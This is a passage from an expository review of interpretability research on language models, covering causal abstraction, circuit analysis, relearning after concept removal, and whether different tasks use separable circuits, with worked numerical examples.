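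The analogy fails at Simon's second condition. An attention head can respond to a single earlier token rather than to an average over the stored context, as the duplicate token heads do with the first "John". The store changes slowly, but even one added word, such as "not", can have a large and immediate effect on everything that follows.

### Training as time

Training repeatedly measures the network's error and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the resulting equations for a simple kind of network, one with a layer of hidden neurons and no nonlinear functions. Such a network learns modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. The strength *s* of a mode measures how strongly the training data link the two patterns.

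Let *a* be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and *b* the weight from there to the output pattern, so that the network has learned the mode to the extent *u* = *ab*. Gradient descent gives

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)

τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If *a* and *b* start equal, they stay equal, and the product follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

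A mode's strength *u* grows slowly while it is small, then faster, and levels off at *s*. A mode that starts at *u*₀ reaches half its final strength at time (τ/(2*s*)) ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀). With *u*₀ = 0.01, this takes about 0.95τ for a mode with *s* = 3 and about 2.30τ for a mode with *s* = 1. At 0.95τ the weaker mode has reached only 6 percent of its final strength, so learning looks like a sequence of stages even though both modes are growing throughout.

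For the modes to evolve independently, the inputs must be whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance), the starting weights must line up with the modes of the data, and each mode must use its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others. Under these conditions the modes never interact, which is stronger than near-decomposability because it holds on every time scale. From other starting points, the equations contain extra terms through which modes compete. In simulations with small random starting weights, the modes followed the exact solution closely, with some delay. A nonlinear network did the same on that task, but Saxe and colleagues expect this to depend on the problem.

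This theorem is about linear networks, and the separate parts it describes are modes, not neurons. If a mode's direction in the hidden layer involves all the hidden neurons, ablating one neuron damages many modes at once.

Ordinary components can also be separate under ablation but coupled under training. In the earlier example of two heads whose outputs add up, the heads are causally separable. But if each head outputs 1, the correct sum is 2, and an experimenter holds one head at 0 and resumes training on the squared error, the other head's output rises towards 2, because the error depends on the sum. Ablating a head therefore measures what it contributes to the current network, not how well the network would do without it after retraining.

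### Relearning what an experimenter removed

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tried to remove the concept of place names from small language models trained to label names in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, then set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers, in neurons that had previously responded to similar words.

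The retraining used labelled examples of the same task, so the model may have learned some of the task anew. The ranking worked less well in a second model, DistilGPT2, where pruning the top half reduced performance by 0.05 and pruning a random half reduced it by 0.22. Even the randomly pruned model recovered fully after eight passes, though more slowly.

To distinguish knowledge a model relearns from knowledge it had retained, later studies retrain the model on other material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, then recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), erased clauses returned after fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, and nearly all of the relevant weight change was in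 the direction opposite to the erasure. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the knowledge had remained in the first two thirds of the layers, where unlearning barely changed the internal representations. The representations changed sharply only near the output.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such a remnant lasts. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output. Their internal representations of those rules stayed almost intact for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps, and the models could still interpret the rules when a prompt used them.

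The suppression of behaviour and the loss of representations depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each weight update. A steady push in one direction moves a weight by about η*t* after *t* steps, whereas random pushes move it by about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady pushes and 1/η² for random ones. Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates and found the 1/η pattern for suppression and the 1/η² pattern for loss. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take ten times as many steps and loss a hundred times as many.

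A similar gap appeared in an eight-layer model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model's ability to write French declined before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered its French immediately if French text returned to the training data before this deterioration, but relearned it much less easily if the text returned afterwards. Tests on two larger code-writing models showed similar gaps only in limited cases.

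These experiments show a fast and a slow process, which is only part of what Simon required. In the building, the slow process is heat passing between subsystems, whereas in the fine-tuned models it is noise accumulating in the weights. The experiments do not divide the network into subsystems.

### Circuits that change during training

Circuits can also reorganise during the original training, without anyone removing a part. Researchers can watch this in the Pythia language models, whose developers published copies saved throughout training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the indirect object task through these copies. Within the first 3,000 steps, performance falls below chance before it recovers. In the 160-million-parameter model, this happens while the general prediction error is still falling. The mature circuit no longer shows the causal arrangement behind the dip.

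Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The one-billion-parameter model reached 99.0 percent accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000 and ended at 94.8 percent. Meanwhile, control of this choice passed from two attention heads to a third. Yao and colleagues also counted the neurons at the subject noun needed to account for at least half of the behaviour in tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Eighteen of the 21 were still in the set at the end, but neurons that stayed relevant now worked through a different head.

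The circuit can therefore look fixed over a short stretch of training but change substantially over the whole run. An engineer monitoring the two early heads would have lost track of the behaviour, and the model's accuracy would have shown little sign of the change.

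## When can a group of components count as one causal variable?

Claims about circuits are usually about groups of components. When researchers call three heads in GPT-2 small "the name movers", they treat three vectors as a single variable, the name that goes to the output. Simon similarly used one thermometer reading to represent the temperatures of all the cubicles in a room. Under the theory of causal abstraction, such a replacement is legitimate when interventions on the detailed causal model (here, the network) and on the simpler one (the proposed algorithm) give matching results.

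### Two networks that add

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher proposes that it follows this algorithm:

*S* = *a* + *b*

output = *S* + *c*

The network has two hidden neurons, and neither of them holds *a* + *b*:

*h*₁ = 2*a* + *b*

*h*₂ = *b*

output = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 + *c*

Half the sum of the two neurons equals *a* + *b*. On the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons have values 4 and 2, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 7), they have values 13 and 5, and the output is 16.

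An interchange intervention can test whether the pair of neurons plays the role of *S*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating the term as a synonym for activation patching. The experimenter copies neuron values from a run on a source input, here (4, 5, 7), into a run on a base input, here (1, 2, 3). To test for abstraction, she also makes the matching intervention on the algorithm and compares the outputs. Copying both neurons makes the network output 18/2 + 3 = 12, and setting *S* to 9 in the algorithm while leaving *c* at 3 also gives 12. Copying *h*₁ alone gives 10.5, which no whole-number value of *S* can produce.

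A second network also gets every sum right, so its answers to ordinary sums don't distinguish it from the first. Its hidden neurons hold *a*, *b* and *t* = *b* + *c*, and its output is *a* + *t*. Copying *t* from the source run gives 1 + 12 = 13, so *t* does not play the role of *S*. This result fits an algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first.

### The two maps

The formal definition uses two maps. The first, τ, translates a state of the network (a value for every variable) into a state of the algorithm. In the first addition network, it keeps the inputs and the output and replaces the two neurons with half their sum. The second, ω, translates interventions, so that "overwrite *h*₁ with 13 and *h*₂ with 5" becomes "set *S* to 9". The algorithm *H* is an exact transformation of the network *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

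τ(Solve(*L*ᵢ)) = Solve(*H*_ω(*i*))

*L*ᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Solve gives the state that a model computes. For the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. For the right side, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. In the example, both sides give *S* = 9 and an output of 12. The map ω must also respect inclusion. If one intervention on the network does everything that another does and more, the same must hold for their translations.

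Exact transformations, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017, allow τ to mix all the network's variables together. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern proposed a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables and its value depends only on that cluster. Clusters may not overlap, and the abstraction ignores any variables outside them. Geiger, Harding and Icard present a version in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) in which only interventions on whole clusters have a translation, so overwriting *h*₁ alone has no counterpart in the algorithm. They trace the idea back at least to Iwasaki and Simon (1994), who used equilibration and exogenization to turn one causal model into another.

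They also show that every such grouping can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. In the addition network, merging the two neurons produces a variable whose values are pairs. The pairs (3, 3), (4, 2), (5, 1) and (6, 0) arise from inputs where *a* + *b* is 3, and merging values turns these four into a single value.

### States with the same label must act alike

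Merging values is safe only if the merged states have the same effects on everything downstream. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, call this the abstract invariance condition. If τ gives two low-level states the same label, each cluster's mechanisms must produce equally labelled results from both, whatever the values of the background factors outside the model. They prove that a high-level model with all the right observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities exists if and only if the low-level model, or another one with the same probabilities, meets this condition.

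In their example, total cholesterol fails to count as one causal variable. In a simplified model, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if an experimenter sets LDL cholesterol high and HDL cholesterol low, and 0.1 if she does the reverse. Counting high as 1 and low as 0, total cholesterol is 1 in both cases, so setting it to 1 has no definite effect on disease. The difference between LDL and HDL does count as one variable, because it merges only "both low" with "both high", and the probability of disease is 0.1 in each.

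The condition can fail even when the simpler model gives the right answer on every input. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It has three hidden neurons:

*y*₁ = max(*x*₁ − *x*₂, 0)

*y*₂ = max(*x*₂ − *x*₁, 0)

*y*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂

and its output is half their sum. They drop *y*₃, letting the output read the two inputs directly, and merge *y*₁ and *y*₂ into a switch that is on when *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The resulting algorithm outputs *x*₁ if the switch is on and *x*₂ if it is off. They present this as a constructive abstraction, but an interchange intervention contradicts it. On the base input (2, 5), *y*₁ and *y*₂ are 0 and 3. On the source input (5, 2), they are 3 and 0. Copying them over should turn the switch on and change the output to 2, but the network still outputs (3 + 0 + 7)/2 = 5. With (3, 2) as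 the source, the switch is also on, and the output is 4.

So two states with the same label have different effects, while two states with different labels have the same effect. The variable that satisfies the condition is *y*₁ + *y*₂, the distance between the two numbers. A researcher who recorded the neurons could tell with perfect accuracy which number was larger, although the network does not use that fact.

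Recorded data can also mislead even when the grouping is sound. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, patients may take two doses of a drug. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and only they benefit. About 85 percent of those who take both doses recover, but if a doctor made everyone take both, only 50 percent would. A high-level model with one treatment variable can match all the observed frequencies and still predict that 85 percent would recover if everyone had to take both doses, while a different model with the same variables correctly predicts 50 percent. Researchers who name a group of heads based on recorded activations therefore still have to intervene to check what the group does.

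### Interaction inside a group and between groups

Grouping components can place their interaction inside a single variable. In the two-head network that outputs max(A, B), the heads are not causally separable. But the output is 1 whenever at least one head is on and 0 otherwise, so "at least one head is on" meets the invariance condition as a single variable. A researcher who uses this variable does not need to know how the two heads interact, but can no longer predict anything about head A in particular. Merging every component of a network into one variable would always be valid, but it would explain nothing.

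Causal abstraction does not require different groups to be separable either, as long as the high-level model reproduces their interaction. For example, the knob and the igniter of the gas grill can each be a variable in a model where the flame is their product. In GPT-2 small, the effects of replacing the 26 circuit heads and of replacing the other 118 heads were not additive. This rules out a high-level model in which the two groups contribute additively, but not every model that has one variable for each group.

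Most circuit studies test a much simpler high-level model than the one they describe. Geiger and colleagues represent circuit analysis with three variables, which are the prompt *X*, the output *Y*, and a switch *Z* that is 1 when the experimenter has cut the connections outside the circuit and 0 otherwise. *X* and *Z* both affect *Y*, which is the full network's output when *Z* is 0 and the behaviour that the circuit should preserve when *Z* is 1. This three-variable model is an exact transformation of the network if and only if the circuit preserves that behaviour under the ablation. The 87 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect object circuit comes from a graded version of the same test.

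The switch has only two positions, but an experimenter could ablate the 118 outside heads in 2¹¹⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁵. A circuit can pass when all of them are ablated and fail when only half are. The model also has no variable for the repeated name or for the name to copy. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. To test the roles of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers as one algorithm, a researcher would need a variable for each role and interchange interventions on the matching groups of heads.

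### Features that share neurons

Constructive abstraction forbids overlapping clusters, but networks often spread several features over the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues deal with this by changing the variables before forming clusters. In one of their examples, two neurons hold two binary inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂

*y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

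The input (1, 1) gives *y*₁ = 1.28 and *y*₂ = 0.60. If an experimenter copies only *y*₁ into a run on (0, 0), the neurons then encode *x*₁ = 1.20 and *x*₂ = 0.44, so she has changed both features to values they don't normally take. If she instead rotates the neuron values back by 20 degrees, overwrites one coordinate, and rotates them forward again, she changes only one feature.

A reversible change of variables like this rotation is a bijective translation. Geiger and colleagues define modular features as variables that such a translation can produce and that have separate mechanisms, meaning that interventions on them obey two laws. Interventions on different features give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same feature replaces the first. The digits of a number obey both laws, even though a single variable holds them all. Setting the tens digit of 47 to 9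 and the units digit to 2 gives 92 in either order, and then setting the tens digit to 3 gives 32, whether or not it was first set to 9. Flipping a bit breaks the second law, because a second flip undoes the first instead of replacing it.

Modularity in this sense is easy to achieve. Single neurons, perpendicular directions in activation space and whole attention heads all qualify, as would the coordinates after a rotation by any other angle. Modularity is also weaker than causal separability. The network in the example outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the effect of *x*₁ still depends on *x*₂ after the rotation.

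Distributed alignment search trains a rotation so that interchange interventions on the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. A standard test is hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm for three shapes and verified the match in code. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. When they instead trained a network on the task, the algorithm was not apparent from its weights, but a learned rotation aligned the network with the algorithm.

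Such an alignment labels a hidden state by the input that produced it, so it has no label for states that no input produces. It also fails if two inputs produce the same hidden state but require different labels.

### Leaving out time

A high-level model can also omit the steps by which a system reaches its final state. Suppose two variables update each other repeatedly:

next *x* = 0.5*y* + 1

next *y* = 0.5*x*

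Disturbances shrink at every step, so the variables settle at *x* = 4/3 and *y* = 2/3. Removing the word "next" gives a static model in which *x* and *y* cause each other, and its solution is the same. Rubenstein and colleagues showed that abstraction can produce such cycles from a detailed model that has none.

If an experimenter holds *x* at 2 at every step, *y* settles at 1. Setting *x* to 2 in the static model also gives *y* = 1. If she sets *x* to 2 for one step and then releases it, the system returns to its old resting state, and the static model has no corresponding intervention. The static model is therefore an exact transformation only for interventions that last. This matters in practice because, in the looped language model Ouro, later loops rebuilt a concept that experimenters had removed in a single loop.

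Geiger and colleagues apply the same idea to bubble sort, an algorithm that passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. Their detailed model has variables for every comparison and for the list after every pass. They drop the comparison variables and merge the successive values at each position into one variable, whose value is the whole history of that position. For the list 3, 2, 1, the first position holds 2 after one pass and 1 after every later pass. Finally, they keep only the value at which each history settles, which leaves a model that maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one, with no variables for the passes.

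Near-decomposability is a reason to expect an aggregate to meet the invariance condition. If the high-level variables in the two-room building are the rooms' average temperatures, the condition requires that two states with the same averages lead to the same averages later. This holds exactly when every coupling between the rooms is equal. It holds approximately when the rooms touch at only one pair of cubicles, because heat soon spreads evenly within each room. Fast mixing within a group therefore makes its average a nearly valid variable. Attention heads in the same layer do not affect one another, so they cannot mix in this way, and researchers have to test the condition for each group.

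### How far off is an approximate abstraction?

Exact transformation either holds or fails, and an algorithm that people can understand will rarely match a trained network exactly. Geiger and colleagues therefore define approximate transformation, in which the researcher chooses how to compare the algorithm's result with the network's, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number.

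The last choice can matter a lot. In an example based on theirs, the detailed model adds two whole numbers, and the simple model rounds each down to a multiple of ten before adding. The researcher compares the simple model's sum with the detailed model's sum, rounded down the same way. The simple model is 10 too low whenever the units digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is 4.5, the largest is 10, and the two models agree 55 percent of the time.

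Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Beckers and colleagues instead proposed using the largest error. Geiger and colleagues think the right measure depends on the purpose, and that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input.

### More than one algorithm for the same network

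More than one algorithm can get a perfect score on the same network. The second addition network has hidden neurons *a*, *b* and *t* = *b* + *c*, and outputs *a* + *t*. If the neurons are the variables, the network adds *b* and *c* first. But a reversible linear change of variables gives the coordinates *S* = *a* + *b*, *b*, and *c* = *t* − *b*, and the output is then *S* + *c*. Setting *S* to 9, its value in the source run, and leaving the other two coordinates alone gives 9 + 3 = 12, which matches the algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first.

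Each algorithm is therefore an exact abstraction of this network under some linear map. If only rotations are permitted, only the first algorithm qualifies, because no rotation of the three neurons makes the second alignment work. So which algorithm the network counts as following depends on which maps are permitted.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with two logic circuits. One checks whether the first pair of bits matches (*B*₁) and whether the second pair matches (*B*₂), then outputs whether *B*₁ equals *B*₂. The other also checks the first pair (*D*₁), but its second intermediate variable (*D*₂) already holds the final answer, which the output copies. A reversible translation turns the second circuit into the first, even though they look like different procedures, because comparing *D*₁ with *D*₂ recovers *B*₂.

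Changing *B*₁ in the first circuit always flips the output, while changing *D*₁ in the second never does. To imitate a change to *B*₁ in the second circuit, an experimenter has to change *D*₂ as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that one can divide the same system into different variables depending on which operations one treats as basic.

This makes it hard to argue that a network has one true decomposition. Researchers can still have good reasons to prefer one decomposition over another. For example, software overwrites a neuron or a head in a single operation, so a description in terms of heads yields predictions that are easy to test. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of units open and treat the usefulness of any decomposition as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. The result of a separability test depends on the chosen units, as *B*₁ and *D*₁ show, so researchers have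 to report the units along with the result.

### Which maps should count?

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can align with the same neural network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, go further and prove that, with no limit on the maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. Their theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, and it rests on five assumptions:

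- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for current networks. Roughly, the theorem holds because a hidden state identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can compute from that state everything the algorithm would compute from the input. When an intervention combines parts of two runs, the map can assign the combination to any hidden state that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

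Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. They trained small networks on hierarchical equality to over 99 percent accuracy and compared linear maps with nonlinear ones. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With nonlinear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested which layers held the variables. Nonlinear maps reached more than 80 percent even on networks with random weights.

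Sutter and colleagues found the same with indirect object identification. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names in the sentence. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet a nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave near-perfect alignment at every step, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

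An untrained model has not learned any procedure for the task, so a high score from an equally powerful map is weak evidence that a trained model has learned one. Memorising the training examples does not explain the scores, because Sutter and colleagues measured them on held-out data. They stress that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. For an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, even the nonlinear maps stayed at about 50 percent, and further tests suggested that the maps were too small.

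One response is to allow only linear maps. That rules out the trivial alignments but assumes that networks store features linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are not stored that way, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from hidden states. One partial remedy from that debate is to control for how much a probe could memorise, and Arora and colleagues applied it to causal abstraction in 2024.

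Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the problem to an older philosophical question about when a physical system implements a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between the states of the two. Critics replied that this made implementation trivial, and David Chalmers answered that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement is still too weak if one can redefine the parts without limit.

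Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that looser limits on the maps allow too many claims about what a system represents, and that the most productive way to study the question is through generalisation and prediction. For the addition networks, a researcher could fit the map on small numbers and then use it to predict the results of interventions on large ones. If the map only encoded the right answers for the small numbers, there would be no reason to expect its predictions for the large ones to be correct.

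## Do different tasks use different circuits?

Researchers usually name a circuit after the task on which they found it, which suggests that the model uses those components specifically for that task. If so, ablating them should damage that task and leave unrelated tasks mostly intact. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by ablating the circuit for one task and measuring the model's accuracy on others. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on its own task.

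### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani used five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. They gave the models six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification (IOI)
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage
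- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science exam questions

They extracted a separate circuit for every prompt. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version, such as the same question with the answer options reordered. For each component, they multiplied the difference between its outputs on the two prompts by a gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the right answer changes with that output. The product estimates the effect of activation patching without a separate run for each component. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the gradient differently.

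The top-scoring 10 percent of components formed the circuit for that prompt. The circuit for the task consisted of the components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of its prompts. Li and Subramani then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average. The average gaps over all models and tasks, in percentage points, were as follows.

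| Circuit made of | Method | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Ablating the RelP circuits of heads and blocks did little damage even to their own tasks, so the small gap between that damage and the damage to other tasks is weak evidence either way. Ablating the EAP-IG circuits damaged their own tasks substantially and the other tasks almost as much.

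### Why circuits of heads and blocks overlap

Some of this overlap follows from the method. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, for a total of 234 components, so the top 10 percent is 24 components. Over 90 percent of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 MLP blocks must share at least 22 of them, regardless of the tasks. The circuits for logical expressions and for IOI were identical.

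This problem affects the Llama and Qwen models less. Most components in their circuits were heads, and the circuits for two tasks shared a little under half of the components that appeared in either one. Yet the EAP-IG gap was also close to zero in these models, between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the result isn't specific to Gemma.

Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the components they shared and the components exclusive to one task, and ablated each set alone. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components generally hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more. But ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks, so some specialised parts exist at this level.

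In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the tokens most relevant to each task, such as the digits in addition, the names in IOI, and the words "true" and "false" in logical expressions. These shared components look general-purpose, though Li and Subramani did not analyse what the MLP blocks do. Two tasks can also share a component because it stores different features for each of them, as expected under superposition.

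### Neurons are more specific but less consistent

For most pairs of tasks, when circuits were made of neurons, less than a fifth of the neurons in either task's circuit were also in the other's. The exception was the two ARC tasks, whose circuits shared 35 to 56 percent of their neurons. This is unsurprising, since their questions come from the same benchmark.

Different prompts for the same task also used different neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for a single prompt has about 24,000 neurons. On average, only 2,242 neurons, or 9.4 percent of that number, appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts. For addition, the figure was 4 percent. For heads and blocks in the same model, it was between 91 and 100 percent on every task. Li and Subramani's results therefore leave researchers to choose between units that recur across prompts and units that distinguish one task from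 another.

The recurring units may explain little about how models perform IOI. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit left the models' accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network finds. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. The second ablation removed at least four times as many features, which may account for some of the difference. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

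None of these tasks requires several steps or a long answer, and the models are small by current standards. Li and Subramani leave open whether a larger model might have the capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Does a shared component mean a shared procedure?

According to Li and Subramani, earlier studies took components shared between circuits as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about coloured objects and found that 78 percent of the attention heads were the same. Lan, Torr and Barez reported that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a shared subcircuit.

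Their own results weaken the inference, because addition and science questions also share many components, and there is little reason to expect those tasks to share an algorithm. A component may appear in two circuits because both tasks use the same step, or because the model needs that component for nearly everything. Researchers have to include unrelated tasks in the comparison to distinguish these two explanations.

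Other researchers had looked for modules directly in a network's weights. Casper, Hod, Filan and colleagues used graph clustering in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They treated neurons as points and weights as links, and searched for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them, like the blocks in Simon's coupling matrix. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained masks over the weights to find the ones that a given function needs.

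In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) also trained masks, but over activations. They left the weights unchanged and mean-ablated the neurons outside the mask, so the result is a circuit in the same sense as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Four of them combine or select between two strings. The other six change a single string, and on the input A B C D they give these results:

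- copy: A B C D
- echo: A B C D D
- repeat: A B C D A B C D
- reverse: D C B A
- swap: D B C A
- shift: B C D A

These operations are related by design, so a network could reuse one operation as part of another. Mondorf and colleagues found a circuit for each operation, ablated everything outside it, and tested what remained on all six operations. They also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either circuit. The table gives the percentage of strings that each circuit got exactly right.

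| Circuit kept | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| echo | 83 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| shift | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| repeat and reverse | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| swap and reverse | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |

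The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can also copy, but the copy circuit can't perform those three tasks. The copy circuit is also the smallest, with 13 percent of the neuron activations. One would expect this pattern if copying were one step in the other three operations, but it does not prove that the network reuses that step.

Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to which tasks they could do. The reverse and swap circuits each keep 16 percent of the activations, and 42 percent of the activations kept by at least one of them are kept by both. For two random selections of that size, the figure would be about 9 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the match because circuits concentrate in certain modules. For example, the copy circuit keeps almost nothing in the decoder's MLP blocks. Despite the overlap, the reverse circuit got only 1 percent of the swaps right.

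The repeat and reverse circuits score only 6 and 0 percent on the echo task, but the two combined score 78 percent. Mondorf and colleagues regard this as a sign of some modularity. They suggest this may happen because the added neurons shift the network's internal state towards one from which it can perform another operation. The full model had already learned to echo, so the combined circuit may have recovered that ability instead of building it from repeating and reversing.

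The same combination of the reverse and repeat circuits reverses only 10 percent of strings, while the reverse circuit alone reverses 96 percent. The choice of ablation values may be partly responsible, because the neurons outside the combined circuit were set to their averages from the repeat task. But none of the reverse circuit's neurons were ablated, so their ability to reverse a string depends heavily on what the neurons around them are doing, and they are not causally separate.

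### Selective damage without modules

If ablating a circuit of neurons impairs one task but not others, the circuit can seem to be a separate part. Neuropsychologists have long debated the same inference about brain injuries. As Bullinaria describes it in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, the inference usually starts from a double dissociation, in which one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another can do task 2 but not task 1. A natural explanation is that each patient has lost a different module.

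One patient, CAV, could read 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones. Another, PW, could read 67 percent of concrete words but only 13 percent of abstract ones. It looks as though the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced a double dissociation of this kind in an artificial neural network that had no such modules. The network had learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. It represented meanings with 98 units, and concrete words activated more of them than abstract words. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped the network settle on the right meaning. Removing connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly made the network worse at reading abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly made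 it worse at reading concrete ones.

McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words have more features than abstract words, so they benefit more from the clean-up loop and depend less on the direct path from the letters. Both kinds of words go through the whole network but rely on its parts to different degrees.

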